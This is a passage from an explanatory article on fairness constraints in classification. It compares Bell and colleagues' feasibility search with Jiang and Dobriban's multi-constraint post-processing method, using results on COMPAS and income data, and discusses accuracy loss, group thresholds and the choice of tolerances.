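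Precision has no such simple formula, so Bell and colleagues had a computer count the combinations of whole-number percentages that keep the gaps in miss rate, FPR and precision within a tolerance. Raising the tolerance from zero to 10 points increased the count from 3,640 to 199,314. More combinations were possible when the base rates were close together, when they were near 50%, and when precision was high.

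For the lender, such a solution might come from better data that gave both groups a TPR of 60%, with an FPR of 6% in group A and 1.5% in group B. Precision would be 91% in both groups, and all three gaps would be under 5 points. But defaulters in group A would be four times as likely to get a loan as those in group B. The gaps in the unconstrained metrics would also be large, at 20 points for selection rates and 21 for false omission rates.

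### How often a fair selection exists

Bell and colleagues used ratios in their experiments on real data because rates that differ by only a few points can still have a large ratio. They required the ratio between groups to be between 0.8 and 1.2 for miss rate, false positive rate and precision. For each of 32 combinations of outcome and protected attribute from five datasets, they searched for a set of people to select that met these limits without lowering precision. They capped precision at 70%, so that 30% of each selection would be mistakes.

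A qualifying set existed at some selection size in 29 of the 32 combinations, and at every size tested in 15.

| Outcome and groups | Lowest and highest base rates | Share of people that could be selected |
|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 36% and 47% | Any |
| Travel time, by race | 49% and 69% | 5–55% |
| Diabetes, by sex | 45% and 90% | 5–10% |
| Ukrainian test, by sex | 4% and 11% | None |
| German test, rural and urban | 9% and 27% | None |

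Bell and colleagues attribute the differences to how far apart the base rates are and how close they are to 50%. The ratio of the base rates also fits these results well, since the three combinations that failed had the highest ratios, from 2.4 to 3.1. Dividing people into smaller groups can make the problem harder. In the income data, splitting racial groups by sex raised the largest base-rate difference from 20 to 30 points and cut the feasible range from 5–50% to 5–35%.

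They also argue that selecting fewer people makes fairness easier, because a well-calibrated model is more precise about its top candidates. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the precision cap was the same at every size. A very small selection misses most positive cases in every group, so the ratio of miss rates is almost always close to 1. For example, miss rates of 95% and 85% pass the test, even though one group's TPR is three times the other's.

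The larger limitation is that the search used the true outcomes to select people. It proves that a fair selection exists, but a model has to find one from people's features. Jiang and Dobriban make this objection and add that developers usually cannot change the population's base rates.

### Choosing each group's operating point

Jiang and Dobriban search only among the error rates that an existing model can reach. A group's operating point is its pair of TPR and FPR, and their method chooses one for each group:

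1. Train a model that estimates probabilities, then use separate data to draw each group's ROC curve.
2. Find the region under each curve that the model can reach by using different thresholds and randomizing some decisions.
3. Choose the most accurate operating points in these regions that keep every constrained gap within its tolerance.
4. Build a classifier with those rates, using as few extra random changes to decisions as possible.
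5. If no solution exists, multiply all the tolerances by the smallest factor that makes one possible.

The third step is difficult for precision and false omission rates, because they are ratios of the quantities the method can adjust. The solution is to guess a central value q and require every group's rate to lie within half the tolerance of it. For precision, the upper limit becomes:

p × TPR − (q + tolerance/2) × selection rate ≤ 0

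With q fixed, this condition and the matching lower limit are linear in TPR and FPR, so a linear program can find the best operating points. The method repeats the calculation for many values of q and keeps the most accurate solution.

One set of experiments limited the selection, TPR, FPR and precision gaps to 5 points. The other limited the TPR, precision and false omission gaps to 10 points, because a 5-point tolerance often left no solution once false omission rates were included. Neither set constrained all five gaps together. The underlying model was a small neural network. The table shows gaps on new data, averaged over 50 runs.

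| Data and constraints | Accuracy | Selection | TPR | FPR | Precision | False omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, none | 68% | 28 | 27 | 19 | 7 | 3 |
| COMPAS, four gaps at 5 points | 61% | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| COMPAS, three gaps at 10 points | 65% | 15 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Income by sex, none | 79% | 17 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Income by sex, four gaps at 5 points | 75% | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
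| Income by race, none | 79% | 25 | 24 | 9 | 23 | 8 |
| Income by race, four gaps at 5 points | 69% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 23 |
| Income by race, three gaps at 10 points | 57% | 48 | 11 | 57 | 11 | 11 |

The method largely controlled the gaps it constrained. Single-target post-processing had roughly doubled the precision gap on COMPAS, whereas this method kept it at 7 points. That is above the 5-point tolerance, but Jiang and Dobriban count a constraint as met if the average gap is within two standard deviations of the tolerance.

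The unconstrained gaps often grew. With four constraints, the false omission gap widened in all three settings. Elzayn and Goldin's accounting identity helps explain this. When the TPR, FPR and precision gaps are held near zero, the false omission gap makes up most of the unfairness budget, and the loss of accuracy enlarges that budget. Constraining false omission rates for the five racial groups raised the FPR gap from 9 points to 57 and doubled the selection gap.

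Two earlier methods that accept several constraints did worse overall. On COMPAS, Hsu and colleagues' method left gaps of more than 20 points in selection, true positive and false positive rates. A version of the meta-classifier kept the four average gaps between 4 and 6 points, but its accuracy was only 50% and its results varied widely from run to run. On the income data, its accuracy was 79%, but it left 11-point gaps between men and women in both selection rate and precision.

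### Accuracy, group thresholds and tolerances

Much of the lost accuracy comes from the constraints themselves. Jiang and Dobriban also calculated the best operating points using the test data, which no developer could do in practice. Under four constraints, those points reached 62% accuracy on COMPAS and 69% on income by race, almost the same as the method. A better search could therefore recover little of the lost accuracy without a more informative model.

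Like other methods with group-specific thresholds, this one treats people differently depending on their group. Because it also randomizes, people in the same group with identical scores can receive different decisions. The paper reports that it changes only about 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on the income data. These figures count the random changes made after group-specific thresholds are in place, so they leave out decisions changed by the thresholds themselves. The same count would be zero for a method that cut the COMPAS selection gap from 28 points to 6.

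Someone also has to choose the tolerances. *Set to Be Fair* (2025) describes this choice as often arbitrary and hard to interpret. It proposes classifiers that can return several possible labels while satisfying demographic parity. Bell and colleagues recommend setting tolerances in advance, in consultation with stakeholders and subject experts.

Anyone who constrains several metrics at once must also decide what to do when no solution satisfies every constraint. When Jiang and Dobriban applied three constraints to income prediction by race, they had to relax the tolerances in 66% of runs, though usually only slightly. Their method relaxes every tolerance by the same factor. A court that cares more about wrongful detention than about equal precision would need to relax them separately, and would have to decide how much of one kind of unfairness to accept to reduce another.
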